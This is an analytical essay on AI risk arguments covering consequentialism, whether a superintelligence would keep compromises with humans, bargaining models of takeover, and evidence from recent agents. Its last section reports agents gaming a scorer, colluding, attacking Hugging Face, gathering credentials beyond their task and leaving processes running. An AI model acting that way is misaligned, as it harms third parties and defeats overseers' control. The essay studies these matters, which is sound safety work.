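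Byrnes suggested a kind of preference that successors could inherit without becoming pure consequentialists. Suppose a superintelligent AI wants you to end up with power. Its best plan might be to lock you up somewhere safe, take as much power as it can, and hand it over to you later. If it instead wants you to keep power *continuously*, that plan fails. The AI has a reason to pass this second preference on because it is about the world, but it isn't only about how things eventually turn out. Byrnes offered it as a toy example, not as a good motive to give an AI.

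### An honest profit-seeker reviews its motives

Suppose an AI runs an online furniture shop. It wants profit and refuses to lie. Fifty times a year, a customer asks whether a table is solid oak, and the AI loses £200 each time by admitting that the table is veneer. The rule against lying therefore costs £10,000 a year. The AI then examines its own motives and considers deleting the rule.

If the AI decides whether to delete its rule against lying by profit alone, and customers never find out when it lies, it will delete the rule. The rule doesn't prevent this, because it only covers what the AI tells people, and the AI can delete it without lying to anyone. If customers would catch some of the lies and cost the shop £15,000 a year by going elsewhere, the AI will keep telling the truth where they might catch a lie, but it will have no reason to do so anywhere else.

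Now suppose that honesty counts in the review too. The AI considers each lie that results from its decisions, now or later, as bad as losing £5,000. Deleting the rule would gain £10,000 but lead to fifty lies, which the AI counts as a loss of £250,000. It will therefore keep the rule and resist attempts to remove it, for the same reason that Häggström's paperclip maximizer protects its goal. Defenders often argue that an AI will protect its goals from change. Those who do can't also assume that it will protect its desire for profit but let its honesty weaken.

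The AI in this version is both a consistent expected utility maximizer and an impure consequentialist. Its honesty has a price, since it would tell one lie to win a £1 million contract. An AI that refused any amount of money for even the smallest chance of lying would violate the continuity axiom. Whether a money pump could exploit such an AI is disputed. Bales thinks an agent like this never suffers a guaranteed loss, while Gillen says the money pump for continuity needs an extra assumption and some non-trivial arguments to work. The pressure to remove inconsistencies that cause losses therefore gives the AI only a disputed reason to put a price on its honesty.

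The AI could also build a sales bot and train it only to close sales. If the AI's rule is "I do not lie", the bot's lies don't break that rule, and the AI's desire for profit gives it a reason to build the bot. If the AI objects to every lie that its decisions cause, building the bot is worse than lying to customers directly, because the bot will tell far more lies.

Ngo's process begins with a case that the rule doesn't clearly cover. A customer asks, "Is this oak?", when only the veneer is. If the AI cares a lot about simplicity, it might decide that it only ever valued honesty because honesty keeps customers, and then abandon it when lying pays better. If it cares more about preserving its present values, it might adopt a stricter rule against leaving customers with false beliefs. The AI plans equally well in both cases, but they differ in whether honesty counts in the review and whether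 the AI also cares about lies others tell on its behalf.

### Whether Yudkowsky ever required a pure consequentialist

Byrnes wrote that Yudkowsky seems to expect superintelligent AI to behave like a pure consequentialist, at least as a strong default. He based this partly on an essay in which Yudkowsky describes a restaurant customer who keeps paying to swap one pizza for another and ends up with his original pizza. In an earlier post, *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes observed that this is self-defeating only if the customer cares about pizza. If the customer just enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, he is getting entertainment for his money. Byrnes concluded that Yudkowsky had assumed preferences about future states while arguing that AI would act like a utility maximizer.

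Gillen thought Byrnes had misread the essay. Yudkowsky usually states which preferences he is assuming, as when he says that a character in a hospital example cares only about the number of lives saved. He also says that valuing a feeling of certainty while making a decision isn't mathematically improper, though he thinks it unwise when lives are at stake. Gillen added that nobody he knew believed rational agents had to care only about the distant future, since people spend money on theme parks. A commenter on Byrnes's earlier post had pointed out that technical papers on making AI accept correction had defined reward or utility over whole histories, which include actions. Byrnes was not persuaded about Yudkowsky, but he added a caveat to *Foom & Doom 2* and stopped making the claim.

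If Gillen is right that Yudkowsky never held a premise about pure consequentialism, the charge against him is harder to sustain, because he can't have retreated from it. But without that premise, the strong predictions lose a possible source of support, and anyone defending them has to explain why an AI's concerns about its own conduct will be absent or too weak.

Gillen and another commenter do offer explanations. Gillen doubts that anyone can make these concerns robust enough to last as an AI becomes more capable. The other commenter suspects that a utility function with the right properties would be so complex that training is unlikely to produce it. Both claims are about training and could turn out to be false, and neither commenter hides them behind the planning premise.

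Gillen also admitted that for a year or two he had misread Yudkowsky's essays as proving more about AI risk than they do. Byrnes suspects that other devoted readers made the same mistake. Some of what looks like a motte-and-bailey may therefore come from readers who mistook an essay about consistent choice for a forecast of the goals AI will have.

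## Whether a planning AI would keep a compromise with humans

An AI could keep several competing concerns, never become a maximizer with one open-ended goal, and still want things that humans don't want it to have. People who want different things often compromise. Each side gets part of what it wants, and the compromise lasts as long as neither expects to do better by breaking it. The other strong prediction is that advanced AI would not keep such a compromise with humans.

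### Yudkowsky on sunlight

Some people who favour rapid AI development argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) republished from his Twitter posts. He imagines an AI that builds a shell around the Sun to capture its energy. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose that fraction of the energy if it left a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky argues that having so much energy would not by itself lead the AI to leave the gap, just as having $170 billion does not lead the businessman Bernard Arnault to send you $77, which is about the same fraction of his fortune.

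Yudkowsky deliberately limits his comparison with Arnault to superintelligences that don't care about us. Arnault might spend $77 on something he wanted, and an AI that cared about people might leave the gap. But it would do so to protect them, and the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would keep everyone alive. Yudkowsky also believes that nobody can give an AI this concern, but he calls that "a different and longer argument". The essay's title predicts what superintelligences will do without mentioning this condition, but he states it again in his conclusion, so this is not a motte-and-bailey. Still, a reader who cites the essay as proof of the title's prediction leaves out the argument that nobody can make an AI care about people.

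He also considers whether humans could pay for their sunlight through trade. According to Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But the calculation assumes that Sylvania continues to exist and keeps its land. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but people sent them to glue factories because a horse's work can be worth less than its hay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise argues that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or that the jobs will pay enough to live on.

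Yudkowsky is right about the logic. Comparative advantage shows that trading can be better than leaving each other alone. For a compromise to be stable, it must also be better for the AI than taking what humans have, and that depends on how much the AI would lose by taking it.

The argument about sunlight also assumes that some AI would want that much energy. Yudkowsky acknowledges this as an implicit lemma that at least one superintelligence "goes hard enough to eat all the sunlight" instead of stopping after a few gigawatts. Part of his support is an incident with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. In a hacking test, the program o1 had to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the secret text. OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding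 reasoning that reached correct answers, which taught it to notice errors and try other routes. Yudkowsky expects that training AI on harder problems will by default make it try harder to solve them.

o1 met an obstacle and worked around it, which is good evidence for the planning premise. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI would keep seeking more resources, because o1's target was the secret text for one exercise, and OpenAI describes no attempt to gather more computers afterwards.

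### What a satisfied AI might still do

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss AI with limited wants in *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air to breathe don't stockpile oxygen. Wealth and a better world are harder to get enough of. Someone who wants both oxygen and a better world will always have a use for more resources, because one unlimited want is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many strange preferences, and the more it has, the more likely it is that at least one can never be fully satisfied.

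They add that a goal that looks small can still have no natural end. An AI that only wants a certain car to be red could keep spending energy on making sure it is red, then build defences so that nobody can ever paint it blue.

They also argue that humans would probably do badly even if the AI could be satisfied. It might need a whole galaxy, treat humans as competitors, or worry that they would build a rival superintelligence. It might also destroy Earth by starting there, because the easiest way to reach other solar systems is with the materials at hand. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people tend to die "as a side effect" when AI uses the world's resources without caring about them.

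These arguments need different assumptions, and only some of them need an unlimited appetite.

| Why the AI would not leave humans alone | How much it must want | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| It wants all the sunlight | Without limit, or nearly so | It doesn't care about people, and taking their share costs it very little |
| One of its many goals is never fully satisfied | Without limit, for that goal | The goal matters enough to justify the risks of a conflict |
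| It wants to protect what it has forever | Any amount, plus unlimited security | Attacking humans makes it safer |
| Humans compete for the same resources | A large but limited amount | The two sides can't agree on shares |
| Humans might switch it off or build a rival | Possibly very little | It can't rely on humans to leave it alone |
| It ruins Earth while expanding elsewhere | A large but limited amount | It doesn't care about people |

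The planning premise best supports the worry that an AI would act against humans to prevent interference, because even a planner with a modest goal can have a reason to disable people who might stop it. But the planner would need a goal that persists when those people ask for something else, and Soares's argument about wanting didn't show that it would have one.

An AI can always want more without being willing to fight for it, and the argument from one unlimited preference conflates the two. Suppose 1% of all resources gives an AI 99.9% of everything it could ever want, and the other 99% supplies the last 0.1%. It will always prefer more, so Yudkowsky and Soares would count it as unsatisfied. But it would gamble a secure 1% on getting everything only if the chance of success were above 99.9%. The AI with the red car has the same reason for caution, since attacking humanity and losing would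 probably harm the car.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they are talking about a superintelligence, which would face hardly any risk. That answer is consistent with the rest of their view, but it also means that their argument about appetite leads to the prediction only if they add an assumption about power.

### A bargaining example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not an estimate. Humans offer an AI a share *s* of all resources. If the AI refuses and tries to take everything, it succeeds with probability *p* and gets nothing if it fails. If it accepts, humans keep their promise with probability *q*, and if they break it the AI gets nothing. Let V(*s*) be the value the AI places on a share *s*, with 0 for nothing and 1 for everything. The AI prefers the deal when

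*q* × V(*s*) > *p*.

Suppose takeover would succeed with probability 0.7 and the promise is completely reliable.

- An agent whose value is linear in resources, so that twice as much is always twice as good, accepts only a share above 70%.
- An agent whose value is the square root of its share gains less from each addition. It accepts a share above 49%, because √0.49 = 0.7.
- An agent that 1% of resources satisfies completely accepts 1%. Getting all it wants for certain is better than a 70% chance of the same thing.

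All three agents maximize expected utility, but they want very different deals. So even the maximizer premise doesn't rule out compromise.

In an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill described how much a deal with the linear agent could cost. He valued the world economy at roughly a quadrillion dollars, so humans would have to offer $500 trillion to such an AI if it had a 50% chance of taking over. He thought a deal might still be feasible very early on, when the AI's chance of success was tiny.

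If the promise has only a 60% chance of holding, the satisfied agent prefers takeover, which gives it a 70% chance of getting what it wants. Raising its share doesn't help, because it already thought the share was large enough. The other two agents would also refuse, even if humans promised them everything. In this example, no offer works unless the promise is more reliable than the takeover.

The next table shows how the smallest acceptable share changes as takeover becomes more likely to succeed. The first three result columns assume a completely reliable promise, and the last gives the reliability that any deal with the satisfied agent must exceed.

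| Chance that takeover succeeds | Linear agent | Square-root agent | Satisfied agent | Reliability the satisfied agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 1% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 1% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 1% | 99% |

As takeover becomes certain to succeed, the linear and square-root agents both demand nearly everything, so the difference between them matters little. The satisfied agent still asks for only 1%, but the slightest doubt about the promise would make it prefer takeover. If both the promise and the takeover were certain, it would be indifferent, and humans would be relying on how it happened to break the tie.

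A compromise can also fail after the AI has accepted it. If the linear agent receives 40% of resources when its chance of taking over is 30%, it has a reason to keep the deal until that chance rises above 40%. An AI that is rapidly becoming more capable might soon reach that point. Longer deals are also more likely to fail. A promise with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century, which is a serious problem for an AI that wants to protect something for that long, but not for one that will finish its work next week.

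These agents care only about the resources they end up with. Suppose another agent values resources linearly, with all resources worth 1, but thinks trying to seize control is so wrong that it counts any attempt, successful or not, as a loss of 0.5. With a 70% chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.2 to this agent, so it would accept any secure share above 20%. If success were certain, it would accept any secure share above 50%. If the chance of success were 70% but the promise of a share were only 60% reliable, it would accept any promised share above a third.

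Whether an AI would keep a compromise therefore depends on how much it wants, how powerful it is relative to humans, how far it can rely on their promises, and how much, if at all, it cares about its own conduct. The planning premise does not determine any of these, so a capable planner could be any of the four agents.

### Whether unlimited goals are the default

Defenders could close the gap by showing that training will nearly always produce AI with unlimited goals. In an online discussion about how training shapes AI, a participant who had defended the traditional argument drew an analogy to the farthest Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way. Nobody has seen its surface, but we can be very confident that it doesn't match one particular picture, because the picture covers only a tiny fraction of the possible surfaces. The participant thought that goals which turn out well for humans are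 likewise a small fraction of the possible goals, so anyone who claims that AI will be fine by default has the burden of proof.

The other participant called this argument circular because it assumed that goals are unlimited and concerned with outcomes by default, then concluded that limited goals, or goals of other kinds, would be very hard to get. The critic agreed that people had shown that unlimited, large-scale goals lead to instrumental convergence, but said nobody understood the range of possible goals well enough to say that everything outside a very small region would be disastrous. Coherence arguments might have independently supported the assumption about default goals, but the critic said they had drawn a lot of criticism and no responses.

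The participant who had made the comparison replied that it did not seem circular but maybe was, and admitted "a good chance" of being wrong. The conversation ended there, without a real answer to the charge. The charge of circularity succeeds against an argument that relies only on safe goals being a small region, because the size of that region depends on what someone has already decided about the other goals. It does not show that unlimited goals are rare.

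Yudkowsky gives a reason that isn't circular. In MIRI's essay, he suggests that a goal covering everything the AI knows about is simpler than one with an extra mechanism that limits it in space, time and effort. If training produces an AI with a hundred uncontrolled goals, he thinks one of them will probably always benefit from a little more energy. For example, if each goal had an independent 2% chance of being unlimited, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one was.

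However, some goals are limited without an extra mechanism. "Get a ticket for Tuesday's flight" is already limited by its content, and adding a wish to make the ticket ever more secure would make the goal more complicated. Whether training produces limited goals like this one or open-ended goals like endless profit is an empirical question that simplicity alone doesn't settle.

The argument from many goals can also support the conclusion that an AI would keep the compromise. If an AI picks up a hundred preferences, one of them might be a slight concern for people or a dislike of breaking promises. If humans want only a few ten-billionths of the Sun's output, even a very weak preference of this kind could be enough for the AI to let them have it. People who hope for this outcome note that humans often care a little about what weaker creatures want, and will not hurt them for trivial gains.

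Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, that an AI would have to care about humans in exactly the right way. Its other preferences would distort a small concern for humans, just as people who want to preserve nature might still want to edit out parasites that cause agony. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant any wish, including somebody's wish for everyone to die. Or it might decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Any unlimited preference would make an AI want more resources, but a concern for humans would help them only if it had the right content.

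The examples of distorted kindness are a good reason not to expect an AI's slight concern for humans to produce a wonderful future, but a compromise requires less. An AI could completely misunderstand human happiness and still leave a specified territory alone because it had agreed to. It would have to interpret "leaving alone" too, and might find a reading that humans would hate. But a boundary leaves much less room for misinterpretation than "flourishing" does, and the examples don't show that an aversion to breaking agreements would go wrong in the same way.

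### Building AI that wants less

One proposal is for developers to aim for "restraint" instead of giving AI the same goals as its operators. A restrained AI has no scope-sensitive goals, meaning goals for which more is always better. Maximizing profit is scope-sensitive, while finding a cure for cancer is not. The restriction also covers subgoals, so an AI looking for a cure could not set out to acquire as much computing power as possible. The proposal's author worries about any single set of values, including human ones, dominating the future, and thinks restrained systems would have little reason to take over.

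A commenter asked whether one restrained AI could write a detailed plan for maximizing profit while another carried it out. The two systems would then be maximizing profit without limit, even though each one's task has an end. The commenter also asked about a cure with the highest possible success rate, which turns the cancer example into a search that could always use more resources. The distinction is still useful, but developers would have to apply it to whole systems and users' instructions as well as to each model's goals.

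Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an unambitious AI would stay that way. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and hand over all the work. A superintelligence that stops once a job is done might find it just as easy to build something that never stops. In technical terms, satisficing (accepting any result above some standard) isn't stable, because building a maximizer can also meet the standard.

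But meeting the standard only makes building a maximizer acceptable to the satisficer, not preferable to its other options. The danger, as with Agent-4, is that a pure satisficer wouldn't object to building one either. An AI that wanted to keep its own 1% of resources would object, because a maximizer might take that too. Otherwise, developers who want restraint would have to train the AI to object.

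Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) accepts that training will sometimes produce unintended preferences, and proposes satisfying the ones that cost little to satisfy. For example, an AI might care about receiving a high score for each task, which a developer could provide at almost no cost. The essay compares such preferences to human hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but would lead most people to lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

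Developers would first run experiments to find a benefit that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of getting what it wants most among the things that take few resources to provide. They would then give it that benefit after every task, with a small bonus for good work, unless they caught it undermining their control. If all its unintended wants took few resources to satisfy, the AI would have no reason to attempt a takeover while its chance of success was below 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep providing the benefit. That limit is about 89% if the AI is 90% confident and about 59% if it is 60% confident. In the second case, an AI with a 70% chance of taking over would try, as the satisfied agent did in the bargaining example.

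Redwood Research acknowledges that the method doesn't cover ambitious wants that the AI hides, and that meeting the AI's easily satisfied wants could leave the ambitious ones with more influence over what it does. The AI might also be overconfident about its chances, or believe that its developers are deceiving it. Identifying the easily satisfied wants is already difficult. In an informal trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. Redwood doesn't claim that the proposal would work for AI vastly more powerful than humanity, where it still sees a high risk of takeover. This matches the bottom of the table, where the satisfied agent needs an almost perfect promise.

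### Deals and legal rights

MacAskill proposes training AI to be risk-averse about resources, so that, like the square-root agent, it prefers a modest guaranteed amount to a gamble on a much larger one. He thinks rebellions are rare in rich democracies partly because people there already live well and have a lot to lose. Developers could give AI systems an income, pay them for work they would otherwise be unwilling to do, or offer a million dollars to any AI that can show that its goals differ from those its developers intended.

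MacAskill told Wiblin that such deals face two problems of trust. An AI can't sue a company that breaks its word. It also may not be able to tell whether an offer is real, because developers control everything it sees and could have staged the same offer thousands of times as a test. MacAskill believes people can make a lot of progress on both problems. His proposal is for fairly early AI, which might succeed in a takeover but couldn't count on it.

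In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a legal solution to the problem of trust. They expect that, under present law, humans and human-level AI would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. The law treats AI as a company's property. If a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI then has a reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to shut it down quickly, and that gives the AI more reason to strike first.

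In their model, the AI needs goals that conflict somewhat with human goals, the ability to think strategically, and moderate power, but not an unlimited appetite. So the model gives defenders of the AI risk argument a better case that planning leads to conflict than the sunlight essay does, provided that the AI has goals it wants to protect. But the conflict in the model comes from the situation both sides are in, and people can change that situation.

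Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They reject several simpler ideas. Threatening an AI with punishment does little if it already expects humans to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down isn't credible, because nothing commits humans to honour it as AI becomes more capable. A single contract in which both sides promise not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because no one would be left to sue after a breach.

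Courts can enforce small contracts, however. Humans might give an AI some computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each exchange leaves both sides better off, and a long series could become worth much more than what either side could seize by destroying the other. Once an AI owned things, it would also have something to lose, so the threat of fines and other penalties could influence it.

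In the bargaining example, suppose trade makes total resources 50% larger than what the winner of a conflict would have. The linear agent would then accept as little as 47% of the larger total instead of 70%, because 0.47 × 1.5 is about 0.7. Even if takeover were certain to succeed, it would accept about 67%. Trade can therefore make a compromise possible with an agent that always wants more, as long as the agent can't get the same benefits by taking over and running everything itself.

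Salib and Goldstein think that humans may have something to offer for longer than many people expect. Even if AI becomes better at every task, its time may be so valuable that it pays humans to do less important work. The obvious objection, which Yudkowsky illustrates with horses, is that paying humans makes sense only while their work is worth more to the AI than whatever else it could do with the land and energy that keep them alive. Trade seems most promising while AI still depends on human factories, power stations and institutions, and much less promising once it can replace them cheaply.

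Rights might also shorten that period by helping AI systems become rich and powerful. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely to cause harm than it seems, and they don't claim that private-law rights would prevent every conflict. Redwood Research prefers satisfying wants that are cheap to satisfy, partly because this doesn't give ambitious AI the right to outcompete humans in the economy. Worrying about such competition is sensible for the linear agent, whose growing wealth could raise its chance of a successful takeover faster than it raises the value of peace. The worry matters less for an AI that has no use for the extra wealth.

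### One unbounded agent among many

Defenders reply that even if most AI systems would happily compromise, one exception might be enough. Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He compares this to how some people stop working once they have a million dollars, while others, like Elon Musk, keep going. If OpenAI stopped at an easygoing AI, Meta or another company would continue. Yudkowsky sees no natural course of development that produces many superintelligences that are all easygoing, and he recommends an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

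The argument is a good explanation of why an unbounded AI might eventually exist. If developers built twenty systems and each had an independent 10% chance of being unbounded, the chance of at least one would be about 88%. Real systems wouldn't be independent, because companies copy each other's methods. All twenty might be safe or all might be unsafe, depending on whether the shared methods produced limited or unlimited goals.

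But an unbounded AI would still have to defeat its opponents. In a world with many capable AI systems, an AI that wants everything threatens the shares of those with limited goals as well as the human share. The proposal for restrained AI relies on this, suggesting that enough restrained systems could stop an unrestrained one if they minded being dominated enough to act. Its author concedes that this would probably take more systems than if the defenders had ambitious goals of their own.

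Yudkowsky's answer therefore depends on when the unbounded AI appears and how strong it is compared with its opponents. If it came first, or improved much faster than the others, the other systems' willingness to compromise would not help. If satisfied AI systems came first and were much stronger, they could contain it. They might also conclude that the surest way to prevent such a rival is to stop humans from building any more AI. Whether they did that by agreement or by force would depend on how far they trusted humans to keep their word.

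## What AI agents of 2025 and 2026 have shown

Training determines whether AI systems will want limited or unlimited things, and whether they will hold on to what they want when people ask for something else. Soares and Christiano had little evidence about this in 2023, because language models could then do very little without help. By the summer of 2026, developers were running agents that worked for days on their own, and some had broken into the systems of companies unrelated to their tasks.

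### What each view predicts

Soares expected AIs to show more wanting as they got better at long tasks, while Christiano expected that AI could do long tasks and still change its target whenever its operators asked for something else. Both expected agents to take on longer tasks and get better at working around obstacles, so seeing this happen would support the planning premise without favoring either view over the other.

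| What people might observe | Soares's view | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| Agents finish longer tasks and get past more obstacles | Expected, and it counts as wanting by his definition | Expected, but it isn't the dangerous kind of wanting |
| Agents break their instructions to get a higher score | Expected, because training gives AI targets that its developers didn't intend | Expected of AI that earns high reward in many situations |
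| Agents readily drop a long task when their operators change the request | Hard to square with his warning about shutdown | Expected, as long as the target comes from the request |
| Agents keep a target after their operators withdraw it, or carry it into unrelated work | Expected as AI takes on harder problems | Evidence of the dangerous kind, but not that long tasks require it |

Only what agents do after a request changes can distinguish the two views. Nothing in the table would establish that agents acquire resources relentlessly, either. That would require an agent to keep gathering money, computing power or access after it had enough for its task. An incident might show persistence within a task, a goal that lasts beyond the task, or acquisition without limit, and evidence of one isn't evidence of the others.

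### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress on long tasks with a "time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon completes, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 1 hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for its later Claude Opus 4.5. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May, gives a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

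METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how far that model exceeded 16 hours. A correction in March also lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is far too little to account for the increase.

By Soares's definition, the best AI systems of 2026 want things much more than those of early 2025 did. But METR scores only whether a model completes the task, so an agent that would resist being stopped could have the same time horizon as one that would stop when asked. The growth in time horizons could have tested Soares's view if he had named a task that requires the dangerous kind of wanting, as Christiano asked him to.

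### Consistent errors and random ones

An agent can fail at a long task because it pursues the wrong target or because it loses its way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each happens. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

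Suppose an agent should set a dial to 10. If it chooses 7 on every attempt, its mean squared error is 9, all from bias. If it chooses 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 on five attempts, its average is right, and its mean squared error of 18 is all from variance. An agent that always chooses 7 behaves as if it had the wrong goal, while one whose choices scatter looks more like a faulty machine.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, programming problems with automatic tests, and questions about what an AI would do in situations relevant to safety. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 answers to each question.

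In every setting, the models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty might have explained this result. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or programming problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about being disconnected, so it doesn't seem to have a settled view about its own survival, let alone a plan to protect it.

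The results for larger models are less clear. Larger versions of Qwen3 were more coherent on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate an optimization procedure that moves step by step towards a target. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, meaning that the models learned where the target was sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it. This gives some support to 1a3orn's suggestion that becoming more capable competes with becoming more consistent.

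Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be a problem for the strong predictions, because taking over the world's resources would require a very long series of actions that all serve one goal.

Critics think the paper overstates its case. One, who admitted not having read it, suspected in an online discussion that it draws conclusions about one kind of coherence from evidence about another. A mind can be incoherent because its parts work together less well than they could. Google is probably less coherent in this sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can organize far more people and machines around a project. The critic added that a civilization of orcas would be much safer next to nematodes than humans, even if nematodes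 are more coherent.

Another participant objected to a survey that Hägele and colleagues used as supporting evidence, in which people judged more intelligent animals, machines and organizations to be less coherent. The survey asked both whether each one pursues a single fixed goal and whether it undermines itself. Someone with many complicated goals would score badly on the first question even if they never undermined themselves. The participant also pointed out that a less coherent agent could still defeat its rival by being more intelligent.

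Another reason for caution, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that the paper measures incoherence as variance's share of the error, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 1 to 0.5, incoherence rises from 10% to 33%. And a model that reaches its target nine times in ten and fails at random the other time still wants the target in Soares's sense.

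These objections are persuasive against the forecast about industrial accidents, but they don't undermine the measurements, which are evidence against the idea that more capable models automatically settle on a single goal. The measurements are less informative about models that learn the wrong goal from training, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where they thought the training objective matched what people wanted. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting consistent errors could come to dominate as models become more capable.

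### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be beaten through the specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

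METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators found during six days at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt, had disputed Soares's claim about wanting. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting.

The agents soon discovered how to produce the right flags without doing the exercises. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way, so they spent days trying to fool the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, more than stealing answers. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other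 agents' records. Many agents had several motives. OpenAI had not set up the check they were worried about, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

This is very strong evidence of persistence within a task, because the agents treated a rule about how to do the task as another obstacle to completing it. The instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and they often acknowledged that attacking another company was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

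These agents don't fit Christiano's picture of a model that follows its latest instructions. They undermined a test, which he had associated with the dangerous kind of wanting. But he had also expected heavily trained AI to want reward or something correlated with it, and what these agents wanted looks very much like a passing score. Soares had likewise predicted that training would produce targets close to the intended ones but different from them. The attack is therefore evidence against the hope that operators could control an AI's target just by writing it into a prompt, but it doesn't settle which of the two men was right about long tasks.

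The attack also looks more like bias than variance, though nobody has calculated the split. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message system for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Random errors would not have led hundreds of agents to do the same thing. However, these agents were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and most had found the message system while looking for ways to cheat, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to agents in general.

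Some agents acted on ethical concerns. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another proposed emailing a real researcher for access to data, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent in its records tried to alert a human. Byrnes had suggested that an AI's integrity might prevail over its desire to finish a task, but in July it usually did not.

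It is harder to say whether the agents had a goal that lasted beyond the task. Many of them risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others. One agent that was running out of time passed its notes to a newer agent with the same exercise, and the newer agent then directed the work of hundreds of others. Some agents left programs running that would report back after the agents had stopped. A project can evidently outlast any of the agents working on it, so we may not be able to tell when an agent's goals end by looking only at its task.

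There are less worrying explanations for this cooperation. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included working with other agents in some cases, and they may have taken messages from one another as instructions. Some of the agents that took these risks thought they had already lost their chance of passing. Even when the project spread to other companies' computers, its aim was still to beat ExploitGym. In METR's day-by-day account, no human told the agents to stop, so the incident didn't test whether they would have obeyed. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents reported it to the others or decided to wait.

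The agents acquired resources such as passwords and better internet access, and by 13 July they had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's internal systems. In the sample of 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. This is good evidence that agents pursue subgoals useful for many purposes. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would also require agents to take this far enough to disempower humanity, and some of the agents gave up well before that because further effort no longer seemed useful to them. An influential coordinator appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face when its searches found nothing that would help with the exercises, though its record ends soon afterwards. Another agent called off a planned experiment on the scorer after deciding that it was already more than 90% sure of its answer and that the experiment might keep it from passing.

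Other agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help, and hoped to find something interesting and share it. Their acquisition therefore did go beyond any known need, which should worry people who expect an agent with a limited task to acquire little. But it was still far from unlimited.

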